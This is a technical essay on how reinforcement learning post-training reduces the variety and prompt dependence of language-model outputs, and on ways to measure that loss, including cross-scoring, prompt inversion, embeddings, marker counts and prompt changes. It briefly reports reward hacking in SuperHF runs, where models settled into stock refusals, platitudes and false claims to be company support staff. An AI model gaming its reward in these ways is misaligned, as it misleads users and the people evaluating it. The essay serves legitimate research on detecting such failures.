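*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes the policy towards a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Without a KL penalty, the policy should then produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Here, it would produce the stock phrase 60 per cent of the time and the right answer 40 per cent.

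Both methods suit tasks with several good answers that all receive high rewards, but they can't distinguish another good answer from a stock phrase whose reward is too high.

### Correct rewards can also reduce variety

Mathematics problems often have a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Because all correct solutions get the same reward, the formula keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. If one correct method was 15 times as common as another, it stays 15 times as common whatever β is. As β approaches zero, the best policy becomes what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and all the variety in its correct answers kept.

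Real training removes more than that. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model for 20 passes through a set of problems. They then measured, on two harder sets, how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of 256 attempts was. Between the 5th and 20th passes, the single-attempt rate rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the 256-attempt rate fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The model was no less accurate on average, but its attempts at a given problem had become more alike, so extra attempts solved fewer of the problems it usually got wrong.

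Chen and colleagues attribute this to training on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. If a model solves a problem with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even at p = 1/8, this is practically 1 for 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt rate, but it concentrates the policy on the solutions it already samples most. By the end of training, the model solved 64.3 per cent of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16.0 per cent. When they instead trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, the 256-attempt rate on difficult tests rose above that of the original model.

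Dymetman's alternative explanation is that a real network can usually only approximate the filtered model. In a toy case, the reference model spreads its probability over five outputs, three of which are correct. One candidate policy stays close to the filtered model but is correct only 93 per cent of the time. Another puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output and is correct 98 per cent of the time. The concentrated policy scores higher on the penalized objective whenever β is below about 0.064, because its extra accuracy then outweighs its extra KL penalty. The smaller β is, the smaller the gain in accuracy needed to offset a loss of variety.

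Under either explanation, variety can fall even though the reward is correct and the model's accuracy on new problems holds steady, which doesn't fit the definition of overoptimization. The reward also doesn't push the model towards one answer for different problems, because the checker compares each answer with that problem's known solution.

### Most of the loss can come before reinforcement learning

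*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures when a model's outputs lose variety during post-training. The researchers used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. Two of its lines, Think and Instruct, went through supervised training on example answers, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning. A third, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

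| Line | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for little of the loss of variety in any of the three lines. The Think line lost most of its variety by imitating reasoning written by only two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think model's supervised stage and regained some variety with examples from more sources. This suggests that the range of the training data matters, but the lines differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate that cause. Although reinforcement learning in these runs had no KL penalty, it used automatic checks for many tasks, so a flawed reward model might have caused a larger loss.

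The models with less varied outputs were generally better. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the final Think model gave only about 1.3 distinct answers in 16 attempts at a problem, but it was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the base model. A model that ignored the question couldn't be right that often, so this is close to compressed reasoning, with low within-prompt entropy and high input dependence. In creative writing, the number of effectively distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language-model judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

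Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, as at β = 1 in the stock-phrase example. Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety among correct answers by comparing those answers only with each other. This accounted for less than 10 per cent of the total loss on HumanEval (a set of programming tasks), 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, and 83 per cent on a test of following formatting instructions.

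The result also depends on the measure. For the Think model's stories, a count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a check based on wording alone would have shown an improvement. All of these figures describe answers to one prompt at a time, and only the accuracy scores give any evidence of whether answers to different prompts became alike.

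### Sameness across prompts

Experiments that compare answers to different prompts are rarer. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarize Reddit posts, using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. One model had only supervised training, and another then had reinforcement learning against a reward model, with β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, then measured variety among the 16 summaries of the same post and, separately, variety across posts, using one summary of each.

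Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the variety in wording and meaning among summaries of the same post. It also reduced the variety across posts, but much less. A third measure of variety, how often summaries contradicted each other, didn't change meaningfully in either case. With the same reward model, best-of-16 sampling produced summaries that varied in wording and meaning across posts at least as much as those from supervised training, so the reward model alone can't explain the decline across posts.

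The pooled summaries became somewhat more alike, which Kirk and colleagues regard as the first rigorous demonstration of mode collapse across inputs. But a pooled measure corresponds to total entropy, H(Y), rather than input dependence, and total entropy can fall just because within-prompt entropy falls. If these scores were entropies, the identity would imply that input dependence had risen, since total variety fell by less than variety within a prompt. The scores aren't entropies, so this subtraction isn't valid, but they provide no evidence that the summaries depended less on their posts. The summaries didn't get worse overall either, since GPT-4 judged those from reinforcement learning to be better than those from supervised training alone.

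In the same work, a stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and the variety among summaries of one post. It should have preserved more of the reference model's variety, so the trained policies evidently didn't behave like the formula's ideal ones. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in variety in preliminary tests on models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures, which were designed for short texts, work poorly on long answers.

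In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) saw a much clearer collapse. Their method samples a batch of answers, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, trains the model to imitate it and repeats. They measured similarity with METEOR, a machine-translation score for overlap in wording, on pairs of answers from the same set of test prompts. They compared two runs that differed only in the strength of the KL penalty. With no penalty, the answers became very similar and earned the highest reward. With a strength of 0.35, the answers stayed about as varied as the original model's but earned slightly less reward.

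The team noticed repeated content in some of its models, similar to cases from other training runs. This content included apologies with a refusal to answer, irrelevant platitudes at the end of every answer, and false claims to work on a large company's technical support team. The habits often differed from one set of prompts to another, so the team compared answers only within a set. The output of such a model still depends on the kind of prompt, even if it doesn't depend on the specific request.

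The rewards in this comparison came from a second reward model, trained on preferences about different prompts from the first. It still gave the collapsed model the higher score. The two reward models' scores tended to agree, so using a second one trained on similar data did little to protect against an error both had learned.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, because SuperHF measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the original model to the trained one, and the formula for π\* doesn't apply. Reversing the direction doesn't by itself prevent collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for reward maximization with the reversed penalty. In the stock-phrase example, that policy gives the stock phrase a probability of 0.81 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.62 under the usual penalty.

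Mukobi and colleagues also measured reward hacking by how similar the answers were. They had GPT-4 compare the quality of their main models, but not the run without a penalty, so the experiment doesn't establish how much worse that run's answers were.

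## How can the dependence of outputs on prompts be measured?

Mukobi and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to different prompts overlap in wording. Other methods test whether one can work out the prompt from the answer, count how often a particular word appears where it isn't relevant, or check whether the answer changes when the prompt does. Some of these methods detect a policy that gives the same answer to every prompt but miss one that gives good answers and adds "Stay curious!" to each, so the choice of method depends on which failure one is looking for.

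### Scoring every output under every prompt

A language model can calculate how probable any text would be after any prompt, including text it wrote for a different prompt. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang and colleagues, uses these probabilities to estimate input dependence during training. A recipe written for the lasagne prompt should be much less probable after the question about Peru, while a stock pleasantry should be about equally probable after both.

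The procedure, called cross-scoring, takes a batch of P prompts with several outputs for each and calculates the probability of every output under each prompt. The simplest measure is retrieval accuracy, the share of outputs that are most probable under their own prompt. If the outputs don't depend on their prompts, retrieval accuracy falls to about 1/P, which is 12.5 per cent for the batches of eight prompts that Wang and colleagues mostly used. A more lenient version counts an output as matched if its own prompt is among the few that make it most probable.

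A second measure estimates the mutual information. For each output y written for prompt xᵢ, it compares two quantities:

matched = log₂ p(y | xᵢ)

marginal = log₂ [ (1/P) Σⱼ p(y | xⱼ) ]

The matched likelihood uses the output's own prompt, while the marginal likelihood uses the average probability over all prompts in the batch. The estimate is the matched likelihood minus the marginal likelihood, averaged over all outputs.

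The table below illustrates this with an invented example of three prompts with one output each. It gives the base-2 logarithm of each probability, so −20 means about one in a million. In the first three rows, the policy gives a different answer to each prompt. In the last three, it has collapsed and answers "Thank you for this thoughtful question" to every prompt.

| Policy | Output written for | Score under lasagne | Score under Peru | Score under program | Matched − marginal (bits) |
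|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | Lasagne | −20 | −40 | −40 | 1.58 |
| Distinct | Peru | −30 | −10 | −30 | 1.58 |
| Distinct | Program | −45 | −45 | −25 | 1.58 |
| Collapsed | Lasagne | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| Collapsed | Peru | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Collapsed | Program | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.00 |

For the distinct policy, every output is most probable under its own prompt, so retrieval accuracy is 100 per cent. In the first row, the other two prompts add almost nothing to the average, which is therefore about a third of 2⁻²⁰. Its base-2 logarithm is −21.58, and −20 − (−21.58) = 1.58 bits. For the collapsed policy, the lasagne prompt always gives the highest score, so retrieval is correct for one output in three, the rate expected by chance. The mutual-information estimate averages zero.

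### Why the estimate stops at log P

The distinct policy's 1.58 bits is the highest possible score with three prompts. The average over P prompts includes the output's own prompt, so it can't be smaller than 1/P of the matched probability. Taking logarithms gives

marginal ≥ matched − log₂ P

and therefore matched − marginal ≤ log₂ P. The limit is 3 bits for eight prompts and 6 bits for 64. This is the amount of information needed to pick one prompt out of P, so the estimate stops rising once every output identifies its prompt within the batch.

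The true mutual information can be much higher. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that an estimate of this kind is, on average, a lower bound if the prompts are independent random draws. They also showed that leaving the output's own prompt out of the marginal average gives an upper bound. In the example, the upper bound is 20 bits for the distinct policy and about zero for the collapsed one. Cross-scoring is therefore most precise when outputs barely depend on prompts, which makes it well suited to detecting collapse.

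Doubling the number of prompts raises the limit by only one bit and doubles the number of scores needed for each output. Eight prompts with 16 outputs each give 128 outputs, which need 1,024 scores. Training already produces the 128 scores that pair an output with its own prompt. With 64 prompts and two outputs each, the same number of outputs needs 8,192 scores. Scoring finished text is much faster than writing it, but it requires access to a model's probabilities, which outsiders often don't have.

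### What cross-scoring misses

Because the score has an upper limit, a template that names its topic can get the maximum score. If "Lasagne is a rich topic with several key dimensions" is a thousand times less probable after the other two prompts, it scores 1.58 bits, the same as a real recipe.

The upper bound has no such limit, but it may not separate the template from the recipe very well either. A language model scores each word given the words before it. Once a text has mentioned lasagne, much of what follows is nearly as predictable after the wrong prompt as after the right one, whether the text is a recipe or a template. Most of the difference in score between the two prompts may therefore come from the first few words.

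A more practical solution is to use prompts on the same topic. If all eight prompts ask about lasagne but differ in the number of guests, the ingredients or the oven, the template fits them all equally well and retrieval accuracy falls to chance.

Output length can also distort the estimate, because Wang and colleagues' main version divides both likelihoods by the number of tokens in the output. If every output in a batch of eight identifies its prompt, answers of 30 tokens score 0.1 bits per token, while answers of 600 tokens score 0.005. A policy that learns to write longer answers can therefore appear to lose most of its input dependence. They also use a version that divides the result by the standard deviation of the marginal likelihoods, smoothed over training steps. This makes the curve steadier, but its values are no longer in bits and can change just because the standard deviation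 does.

Adding "Stay curious!" to every answer barely changes this measure. If the phrase is equally probable after every prompt, it multiplies all P probabilities by the same factor, which cancels out when one subtracts the marginal from the matched likelihood. Only the per-token version changes, because the answers are slightly longer.

Cross-scoring works much better when the policy replaces whole answers. Wang and colleagues prove that if a policy replaces a fraction α of its outputs with text that is independent of the prompt, the mutual information between prompts and outputs falls to at most 1 − α of its previous value. A policy that gives a stock reply 30 per cent of the time has lost at least 30 per cent of that information. If cross-scoring had previously matched every output to its prompt in batches of eight, retrieval accuracy would fall to about 74 per cent, since one stock reply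 in eight would still match by chance.

The result also depends on which text one scores. Wang and colleagues score a model's reasoning, so their method would have missed much of the collapse in Ye and colleagues' majority-vote run. Scoring only the final answers would have detected it.

### Guessing the prompt from the output

Someone without access to the model's probabilities can have a second model reconstruct the prompt from the first model's outputs. Researchers developed this technique, known as language model inversion, largely to show that outsiders can extract hidden prompts. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) instead uses next-token probabilities, and suggests that they contain much more detail about the prompt than one sampled output does. One might guess from the output "Bogota", for example, that the prompt asked for the capital of Colombia, but not how it was worded.

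Later methods need only the output text. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) introduced output2prompt, which trains a model on about 64 outputs per prompt, joined together. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) needs no training and uses only five outputs, while *PTP* (2026) needs only one output.

Testing for prompt independence with fewer outputs per prompt is stricter and takes less compute. Suppose a policy gives a stock reply 95 per cent of the time and a useful answer the other 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of 64 outputs is useful is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96 per cent, so a method that uses all 64 could usually recover the prompt. The chance falls to 23 per cent with five outputs and 5 per cent with one. The figure for one output describes what users receive much better.

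A guesser's success can also be converted into bits. If q(x|y) is the probability that the guesser gives to the true prompt x after reading output y, then

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + average of log₂ q(x|y)

where H(X) is the entropy of the prompts. With eight equally likely prompts, H(X) is 3 bits. A guesser that always gives the true prompt a probability of one half shows that the outputs carry at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits about the prompt. One that always gives it one eighth, no better than chance, shows only that they carry at least zero.

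Cross-scoring is a special case of this, in which the guessed probability of each prompt is proportional to the output's probability given that prompt. The inequality holds for any guesser, so a frozen model can replace the policy as the scorer. A poor scorer can only bias the estimate downward.

The inequality holds in only one direction, so a failed guess doesn't prove that an output is independent of its prompt. The guesser may simply be bad at the task, or training may have changed the policy's style so much that the guesser can no longer recover the prompt. Output2prompt has some protection against such changes in style, since it kept a cosine similarity above 92 out of 100 when the researchers applied it to other models.

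When prompts are free text, H(X) is usually unknown, but it is the same for the trained policy and the reference model if both answer the same prompts. Poole and colleagues point out that one can still compare how much information two sets of outputs carry in this case, because H(X) cancels out. A fall in the average of log₂ q(x|y) after training is a reason to investigate, even if the total in bits is unknown.

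Reconstructing the whole prompt from an output is harder than choosing it from a short list, which makes it a better test for detecting templates. From "Lasagne is a rich topic with several key dimensions", a guesser could infer the topic but not that the user wanted a vegan recipe for six. The test would still miss a stock ending like "Stay curious!" on a good recipe, because the guesser could reconstruct the prompt from the recipe itself.

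### Comparing answers by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align and is 1 when they point in the same direction. To check for prompt independence, one can compare the average similarity between answers to different prompts with the average between answers to the same prompt.

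Suppose that before training, answers to the same prompt have a similarity of 0.75 and answers to different prompts have a similarity of 0.11. If the similarity between answers to different prompts rises to 0.70, they have become nearly as alike as answers to the same prompt. If instead the similarity between answers to the same prompt rises to 0.95 and the other stays at 0.11, the model's answers to each prompt have become less varied but still differ from one prompt to another.

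*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) shows how easy it is to misjudge what counts as similar. It re-examines a 2025 claim by Jiang and colleagues that language models converge on the same ideas when they answer open-ended prompts. Their threshold for convergence was a similarity of 0.8, far above the median of about 0.11 for answers to different prompts. But answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually have a similar form, so their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

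The claim had some support, since answers to the same prompt crossed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs known to contain different ideas. However, much of the apparent convergence came from comparing answers on one topic with answers on unrelated topics. A test for prompt independence can go wrong in the same way. If an evaluation begins with prompts on many topics and later uses mostly cooking prompts, answers to different prompts will become more similar even if the model hasn't changed.

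Embeddings also reflect more than meaning. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which compares the answers of 105 models, an embedding measure ranked ernie-4.5's content as the most unusual, but this was because of the model's wordiness and formatting. When Parikh limited the models to one-word answers and looked for exact matches, ernie-4.5 was in the more conventional half.

Incoherent text can also look varied. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write programs for open-ended tasks. A base Llama 3.1 model was the most diverse of the versions compared, as measured by embedding similarity, even though very few of its programs worked. A policy that produced different nonsense for each prompt could therefore pass an embedding test for prompt independence, so a separate check that the outputs are usable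 is worthwhile.

The main advantage of embeddings is that they need only text and a model that takes little compute to run. Comparing them should reveal when a model gives the same answer to every prompt, but it is less reliable for detecting a template that mentions each prompt's topic. A repeated closing phrase is also hard to detect this way, because it barely affects the embedding of a long answer.

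### Counting markers

When a habit affects only a few words, researchers need to count how often it appears. They can give both the trained policy and the reference model prompts unrelated to the marker, such as questions about spreadsheets when the marker is "goblin". They can then compare the share of each model's answers that contain the marker.

Detecting rare markers requires many answers. If a word appears in one answer in 2,000, it takes about 6,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Simple word searches take very little compute, so most of the compute goes to generating the answers.

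Rare words also make ratios unstable. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares human and model writing and estimates how common a word is as

(c + ½) / (N + 1)

where c is the number of texts that contain the word and N is the total number of texts. The added half prevents division by zero when the word never appears in the comparison set. Suppose the policy uses "goblin" in 20 of 10,000 answers and the reference model never uses it. The ratio is 41. If the reference model had used the word just once, the ratio would be about 14. A word that went from 100 to 500 answers would have a ratio of only 5, but it would affect far more users. It is therefore better to look at both the ratio and the difference.

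This approach requires knowing which word to count. To find unknown markers, one can count every word and short phrase in two sets of texts and rank them by how much more common they are in one than in the other. *Antislop* (2025) describes a search of this kind that compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by the model gemma-3-12b with human writing. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times more frequent in the model's writing, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs", with small words like "against" removed, was 1,192 times more frequent.

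To find what reinforcement learning has added, researchers should compare a model's outputs with an earlier checkpoint's answers to the same prompts rather than with human writing, because the model may have overused the name Elara before reinforcement learning began. Models from the same family tend to overuse similar words, but these words differ between families, so a list compiled for one model may not suit another.

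Testing many words will also produce many false positives. With a 5 per cent false positive rate, about 2,500 of 50,000 words will pass by chance. One solution is to find candidates with half of the prompts and test them on the other half. It also helps to count how many different prompts a word appears under, which would have ruled out "radar" in Juzek and Ward's abstracts. Someone still has to read examples, since OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

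A single score that combines many markers is easier to report but can hide the problem. *SlopBench* (2026) scored nearly 20,000 outputs from 18 models on four kinds of repetitive writing. The models' ranking changed with the type of writing and the weight given to each kind of repetition, and only one model's rank was clearly established. A general measure of vocabulary was no substitute, because the models' vocabulary was more varied than that of human texts from before ChatGPT in all 72 comparisons, despite their repetitive habits.

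Wu and colleagues recommend reporting several figures for each task and language, including how often a pattern appears, how often it is unwarranted and how often it repeats within an answer. Counting each word separately also helps show when one replaces another during a training run. If "raccoon" replaces "goblin", a combined score might only show that nothing has improved.

Marker counts can also detect the more extreme forms of prompt independence, because a constant answer or a template contains phrases that suddenly become very common, but they miss habits with no fixed wording, such as turning every topic into a lesson about perseverance. Detecting those habits requires a language model to classify the answers, which takes more compute and introduces the classifier's own errors.

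### Changing the prompt

One can also change what the prompt asks for and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If the user asks for a vegan lasagne for two instead of a meat lasagne for six, the ingredients and quantities should change. A template sentence such as "Lasagne is a rich topic with several key dimensions" would stay the same. A policy that picks recipes at random would also give different answers to the two prompts, so as a control, one can reword the original request without changing its meaning. The answers should differ more after a change in meaning than after a rewording.

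Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used this approach to study cultural values. They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism, and tested them at checkpoints throughout training. Each question described an everyday situation and offered two reasonable actions, one for each side. In the default test, the prompt did not mention values. In the steering test, it described one side and instructed the model to answer accordingly.

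The steering test counted a question as passed only if the model followed both instructions. A model that always chooses the individualist action follows every individualist instruction and no collectivist one, so scoring each instruction separately would give it an average of 50 per cent even though the instructions make no difference, while requiring both gives it zero. Dierking and colleagues also presented the actions in both orders and averaged the model's probabilities, so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for its content.

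As training continued, the models got worse at following instructions to take the opposing side. When they failed on these multiple-choice questions, they chose the trained side regardless of which side the prompt requested. This loss of input dependence was partial, affecting the models' use of one kind of information in the prompt, the requested side. They could still answer a question about family with an action related to family, so cross-scoring unrelated prompts would probably not have detected the loss.

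The default test alone couldn't have shown this. A model that leans towards one view when nobody has stated a preference may still follow instructions, just as it may suggest a meat lasagne by default but a vegan one to a vegan. The results also depended on the format. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too.

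The researchers separately asked the models which of the two actions matched a described view. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models also couldn't identify the right action for both sides. This suggests that steering usually failed because the models could no longer connect the instruction with the answer, and seldom because they refused to follow it.

This method takes work, because somebody has to design each pair of prompts and decide what should change, and then a person or a model has to check the answers. It also tests only the details that the designer thought to vary, so a policy that adjusts every recipe correctly but ends each one with "Stay curious!" would pass.

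### Making measurements comparable

All of these methods need a fixed set of prompts, kept out of training. Training batches change at every step, and outputs are harder to match to their prompts in a batch of eight similar mathematics problems than in one with a recipe, a poem and a programming error. For a fixed list of P equally likely prompts, a mutual-information estimate describes how well outputs identify prompts on that list. It extends to the prompts that users send only if the list is a random sample of them. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that if the comparison prompts aren't drawn independently, the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value.

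The set of prompts should be varied, ideally with both unrelated prompts and groups of prompts that differ in a few details. Parikh's results show how much the prompts can matter, even for very simple questions. When the set grew from 31 questions with one-word answers to 96, the new ranking of models correlated at 0.92 with the old one. When Parikh removed the instruction to answer in one word, the correlation fell to 0.58, although the most popular answers usually stayed the same.

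The reference model should answer the same prompts to provide a baseline. Cross-scoring also requires choosing a scoring model. If each checkpoint scores its own outputs, the scorer changes during training. A frozen scorer keeps the standard constant but may be less sensitive to differences in the policy's newer style. Running both on a few checkpoints would show whether the choice affects the trend.

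Several samples per prompt are necessary because one answer may be unusual, and the measure has to account for the number of samples. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. The number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples is 0.75 on average with two samples, but only about 0.13 with 16. Shypula and colleagues avoid a similar problem by comparing pairs of outputs. In this example, the expected share of pairs that differ is 0.5 with either number of samples.

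Parikh took eight samples per question and compared two halves of the same model's answers to measure how much the results varied by chance. The same method works for a checkpoint in training. If retrieval accuracy differs by five percentage points between two halves of the checkpoint's outputs, a four-point fall since the previous checkpoint is weak evidence of a real change.

Sampling settings have to stay the same too, especially temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable outputs. If a policy makes a single choice between a stock phrase and a useful answer, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, it gives the stock phrase 69 per cent of the time at 0.5 and every time at zero. Someone who lowered the temperature between checkpoints could mistake this change for a collapse. Parikh warns that companies hosting models don't all apply the temperature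 a user requests, so it is useful to check how much repeated answers to the same prompt vary.

Finally, every measure has to account for answer length. If answers become twice as long, more of them will contain a given word even if its rate per thousand words hasn't changed. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* deals with this by examining a window of 12 tokens from each text and counting a word at most once per window. A short window would miss "Stay curious!" at the end of an answer, so for closing phrases like this it is better to report the share of answers that contain the phrase, its rate per thousand words and the average answer length together.

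The table shows which forms of prompt independence each method can detect when these conditions hold.

| Method | Same answer to every prompt | Template that names the topic | Marker in an otherwise good answer | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-scoring | Yes | Only with prompts on the same topic | No | Access to a model's probabilities |
| Guessing the prompt | Yes | Partly, if the guess must include details | No | A capable guesser |
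| Embedding similarity | Yes | Unreliably | No | A suitable baseline |
| Marker counts | Yes, through its repeated phrases | Yes, through its fixed wording | Yes, if the wording is fixed | Many answers, and a search for unknown markers |
| Changing the prompt | Yes | Yes, if more than the topic's name should change | No | Carefully designed prompts and a way to check the answers |

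## Does a loss of input dependence give early warning?

A fall in input dependence gives early warning only if it comes before true quality falls, early enough for developers to act. It must also be rare in healthy runs and provide information beyond the signals developers already log, such as reward, answer length and KL divergence.

In Yang and colleagues' medical training run, for example, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240, so an alarm at step 200 would have let developers stop close to the best policy. An alarm at step 400 would still have had some use, because developers usually save copies of the policy during training and can go back to an older one. But to find the best copy, they would have needed the same judgements of quality that the alarm was supposed to replace. An alarm that went off at step 200 in every run, healthy or not, would be no better than a rule to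 stop at step 200.

Developers need a warning because they seldom measure true quality during training. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that they don't usually compare a policy's answers with human preferences at this stage, so the loss and reward can look good until someone reviews the finished model.

### Agents whose reasoning stopped following the task

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who developed cross-scoring. They trained language models as agents, which read a description of a situation, write some reasoning and then choose what to do. They used seven environments:

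- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good
- FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes
- MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems
- Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic
- SearchQA, which requires searching for answers to questions
- WebShop, a simulated online shop
- DeepCoder, a set of programming problems

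Most of the detailed results come from the first four. The team mainly used Qwen2.5-3B, but also trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a model that accepts images. They compared four reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, DAPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO) and trained for up to 400 updates. Each update used 128 attempts, 16 at each of eight prompts. The team tested the policies on 512 other prompts.

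In ordinary training, retrieval accuracy, which is the share of reasoning texts that are most probable under their own prompt, fell well before the success rate did. Five related measures of input dependence also declined. The within-prompt entropy of the reasoning stayed high and at one point rose sharply, so a developer watching for a fall in entropy would have seen nothing wrong.

Wang and colleagues call this an early warning signal, and the order of events supports them. However, they don't report how many updates in advance the signal came, how far the measure should fall before anyone acts, or how often it falls in healthy runs. They also didn't use it to decide when to stop a run. They stopped when the variance of the rewards stayed below 10 per cent of its starting level for five updates in a row, or when the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for five tests in a row.

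The lead may exist because the team measured the agent's reasoning and not its actions. An agent can write the same vague plan for every Sokoban board and still choose its next move by looking at the board. Its reasoning would then lose input dependence while its actions kept it, and success might fall only later, or not at all. With a chatbot, the text that would become generic is the answer the user reads, so the lead might be shorter or absent.

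The team also reports that input dependence declined in all its training configurations. If so, it declined on Countdown too, where ordinary training with the main model reached a peak success rate of 97.9 per cent and the team's remedy for the decline didn't raise that peak. A warning during that run, at least before the peak, would have been hard to tell from a false alarm.

### How well does the measure predict success?

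Wang and colleagues compared runs with different KL penalty strengths, entropy bonuses and shares of prompts used for each update. They calculated Spearman correlations, which show how similarly two measures rank the runs, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 meaning unrelated ones. The best measure of input dependence had a correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, while measures of entropy had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

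A correlation of 0.39 is modest. If input dependence and success roughly follow a joint normal distribution, then for two runs picked at random, the one with higher input dependence is more successful about 63 per cent of the time. Choosing the run with lower entropy would be right about 55 per cent of the time, and guessing at random 50 per cent. Input dependence is therefore better than entropy, but not good enough to decide alone whether to stop a run. The correlation also compares different runs, whereas an alarm has to detect a change within one run.

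Some of the team's other results conflict with this. In one experiment on Sokoban, ordinary training reached a success rate of 12.9 per cent with an input-dependence score of 0.83. A run that learned only from the best and worst attempts at each prompt reached 16.8 per cent with a score of only 0.20. A developer who relied on the score would have stopped the better of these two runs. However, the most successful run in the comparison, at 23.6 per cent, also had the highest score, 1.80. The difference between 12.9 and 16.8 per cent may also be noise, since the team reports 15.6 and 17 per cent elsewhere for what seems to be the same ordinary training.

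A larger set of Sokoban runs allows a better test. The team trained the same model 12 times, mainly changing which prompts it left out of each update. For each run, it reported retrieval accuracy and entropy when the success rate peaked, about when a warning would be most useful. It counted a run as collapsed if the success rate ever fell below 1 per cent. The table lists the runs in order of retrieval accuracy.

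| Retrieval accuracy at peak (%) | Entropy at peak | Peak success (%) | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 1.65 | 16 | Yes |
| 89 | 1.47 | 44 | No |
| 86 | 1.28 | 22 | No |
| 84 | 1.64 | 38 | No |
| 83 | 1.88 | 29 | No |
| 80 | 4.18 | 24 | Yes |
| 70 | 2.94 | 23 | Yes |
| 67 | 1.64 | 42 | No |
| 54 | 2.76 | 17 | Yes |
| 47 | 5.31 | 29 | No |
| 41 | 2.20 | 20 | Yes |
| 36 | 3.01 | 45 | No |

The most successful run had the lowest retrieval accuracy, and the least successful run had the highest. Stopping any run whose retrieval accuracy fell below 60 per cent would have caught two of the five collapsed runs by this point, but it would also have stopped two of the seven stable ones, including the best.

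Pairing each collapsed run with each stable run gives 35 pairs. The collapsed run had lower retrieval accuracy in 19 pairs, barely more than half, and higher entropy in 25. In these runs, then, high entropy at the peak was a better sign of collapse than low input dependence. This agrees with the negative correlations for entropy, which suggest that rising entropy is a weak warning sign.

Twelve runs of one model on one puzzle can't answer the question. A single value at the peak also doesn't show how retrieval accuracy changed beforehand, and a fall from 95 to 80 per cent might mean more than a steady 50. But no fixed threshold works well in these runs, so anyone using retrieval accuracy as a warning would need a rule based on how it changes.

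### The reward was close to the real goal

The rewards in these experiments came from the environments, not from a learned proxy, so the experiments also don't measure overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense. In Sokoban, the agent earned 10 points for solving the puzzle and 1 point for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 points for each action. In FrozenLake, it earned a point only for reaching the goal. The team also subtracted a small penalty for badly formatted output. With few exceptions, an agent that earned more reward was doing the task better.

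When such an agent gets worse, its reward generally falls too, so developers can see the failure on the reward curve. Tracking input dependence could at best help them see it sooner. In overoptimization, the reward curve doesn't show the failure, so a second signal would be much more valuable, but these experiments don't test whether input dependence would provide one.

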